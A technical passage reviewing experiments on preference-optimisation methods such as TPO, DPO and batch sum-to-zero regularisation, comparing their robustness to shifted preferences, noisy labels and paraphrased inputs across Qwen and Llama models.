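The label penalty is TPO's defence against changed preferences. In that test, it raised Qwen's accuracy by only 0.35 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 from the variation between runs. The other defence, prompt shifts, raised accuracy by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. With Llama, the two defences were almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.4 points above DPO.

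The label penalty helped more when the labels followed the same preferences as in training. It added 1.1 and 1.2 points when the prompts changed, and 1.0 and 0.8 when the mix of topics changed. This fits the view that the penalty acts as a general regulariser on parameters that many pairs share, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works by preparing the model for different labels.

The no-reversal argument helps explain the weak result on changed preferences. When Jian and Yang moved most of the weight from fear to anger, DPO still ranked 83% of Qwen's pairs and 87% of Llama's correctly, so the new preferences must have left most pairs in the same order. For a pair whose order did change, the correct ranking is the opposite of the one the training labels imply, and a penalty that shrinks margins towards a tie can't produce that ranking.

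With all three defences together, Qwen scored 85.44 and Llama 88.25 under changed preferences. Qwen's score was only 0.4 points higher than with the prompt-shift defence alone. Jian and Yang also ran the full method on two 3-billion-parameter models, and its average gain over DPO across the four changed test sets was larger, at 4.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 5.2 for Llama 3.2. They did not test the defences separately on these models. The 3B Llama model also gained 5.3 points on unchanged data, where both 3B DPO models had scored lower than their smaller versions. This suggests that DPO training had gone poorly at that size, leaving more room for almost any regulariser to help.

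A developer worried about changed wording can also train on paraphrases, which, unlike shifts of the prompt embeddings, are text that a user might write. *reWordBench* (2025) proposes training reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same input. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on transformed inputs in RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, and it also helped with other kinds of transformation. Policies trained with the resulting reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with a standard one.

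### Labels that are mostly sound

Jian and Yang also trained three Llama models for one epoch on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The ArmoRM reward model picked the best and worst of each model's own responses, so the labels had few random errors. The table compares TPO with the label penalty off (radius 0) and on.

| Model | Label radius | Following instructions | Mathematics | Average of six tasks |
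|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 50.8 | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 53.0 | 8.3 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05 | 53.1 | 8.2 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 65.6 | 21.0 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 77.6 | 20.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 79.6 | 20.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 77.5 | 19.3 | 42.1 |

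DPO averaged 28.3, 37.5 and 41.8 on the same tasks. TPO without the label penalty improved on these averages by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and adding the penalty changed the average by −0.3 to +0.6 points. Instruction-following scores rose in five of the six runs with the penalty, while mathematics scores fell in all six.

Even the gains in following instructions may be due to chance. The benchmark has about 540 prompts, so a score has a standard error of around two points, which is about the size of the largest gains. The 8B model gained two points at a radius of 0.005 and lost them at 0.01. At such small radii, the penalty hardly affects training until margins are large. With a radius of 0.005, the target margin is 5.3, and at a margin of 1 the penalty reduces the slope of the loss by only 2%. If training ends while most margins are well below the target, the penalty will have had little effect.

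For the 1B model, Jian and Yang also tested Dr. DPO, which averaged 28.95 and did best on four of the six tasks. TPO's best average was 28.77. The label penalty adds only about one minute to a training run, compared with about ten for the prompt shifts.

Wu and colleagues found a similarly small effect on RewardBench after training on uncorrupted rankings. A radius of 0.05 raised the 0.6B model's average from 61.2 to 62.6. The 8B model's average stayed at 62.0, but its accuracy on Chat-Hard fell from 45.0 to 43.0.

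Larger benchmark gains from methods with similar names are not evidence for the label penalty. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reports gains of 4.4 points on a mathematics benchmark and 2.7 on a coding one, but the adversary in its method reweights passages within the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. On the coding benchmark, ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored the same as the best version of the method.

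### Random flips and short training

Plain DPO can also resist randomly flipped labels, as Im and Li's theory predicts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, with between 0% and 50% of labels flipped, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared two behaviours, and accuracy stayed high up to a much higher flip rate on the one whose positive and negative examples were further apart in the model's internal representations. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples more clearly and was more robust, while a 3B model separated them less clearly and was less robust.

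When training stops early, each label has only a limited effect on the parameters, so random errors largely cancel. For poorly separated data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for noise correction.

When errors are random, the data are plentiful and well separated, and training is short, a penalty therefore has little to correct in the rankings. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and choosing a noise-aware method if the separation is poor. This is sensible, but they did not test any such method, so their results do not show that one would help. The result also does not cover errors that all push in the same direction, as in the targeted attack where the label penalty did best.

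### Whether any shrinkage would do

Any method that makes the model less confident might have produced the gains above. The simplest is to divide every reward by the same number after training. This never changes a ranking, as the halved rewards in the two-weight example show, and it changes what a policy learns only as much as a larger β would. For example, halving all rewards leads to the same best policy as doubling β in the RLHF objective. A developer who only wants uniformly smaller margins therefore doesn't need an adversary. The penalty adds something when it shrinks the unreliable margins more than the others.

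Raising β in DPO has a different effect. For a log-linear policy, the margins depend on the parameters only through β times their distance from the reference. Every β therefore allows the same implicit rewards, and models fully trained at different values of β would rank all pairs identically. A larger β keeps generated text closer to the reference, so it is a relevant comparison for win rates. It affects ranking accuracy mainly by making the margins grow more in a given number of steps.

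Early stopping keeps margins small, but it can affect the ranking differently from the penalty. In the two-weight example, a single gradient step makes the model favour length even more than full training does, because the length feature has the steepest gradient. The penalty shifts the ranking away from length. Which method works better depends on whether the model learns the misleading features first.

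Some non-adversarial penalties also improve rankings. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces poor generalisation to the reward model's last hidden layer. The reward is the product of a weight vector and the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Ordinary training makes some hidden states much larger in magnitude than others, which can give new responses extreme rewards. The paper's remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), penalises the model when the rewards in a training batch do not sum to zero.

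BSR wouldn't limit the margin in a model that could fit every pair separately, because rewards of 10 and −10 sum to zero, as do 1 and −1. It must therefore work through shared parameters. Hong and colleagues treated a stronger reward model's preferences as the true ones and tested BSR on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. BSR generalised better than ordinary training in all four combinations. At the 8B scale, it added over five percentage points on the hard parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. A policy trained with the BSR reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. These gains are larger than most of those reported for the label penalty, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same data.

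Other work also reduces over-optimisation without an adversary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors and estimates their uncertainty. On the hard part of RM-Bench, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.488 to 0.123. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes over-optimisation in DPO-style methods to unnormalised implicit rewards and adds a term to normalise them. With the flip penalty, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses can still fall together, and the normalisation term addresses this.

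Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jian and Yang ran the comparisons that could separate the label penalty from these alternatives. Five additions would help most:

- label smoothing at the same rate, or, for ranked lists, a random ranking in place of the worst one
- ordinary training saved at several points, with the best checkpoint chosen on the same validation data as the radius
- several values of β for every DPO-based method, since Jian and Yang fixed it at 0.1
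- BSR or another penalty with no adversary behind it
- the average loss on held-out soft labels, which would show whether the penalty reduces over-trust even where rankings stay the same.

Label smoothing is the most important of these, because if it does equally well, the gains don't depend on an adversary. It did poorly in Cho and colleagues' comparisons without added noise, which is a reason to expect little from the flip penalty on ordinary data.

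Tests on natural label errors are also scarce. Most positive results come from label flips that experimenters added, and DPO-PRO's clearest advantage on UltraFeedback appeared under noise strong enough to reverse the preferences. A dataset with several annotators per pair, such as MultiPref, would allow a better test. Researchers could train on one randomly chosen label per pair and score the model against the remaining annotators' votes on new pairs. The training labels would contain real mistakes, near-ties and differences of taste in their natural proportions.
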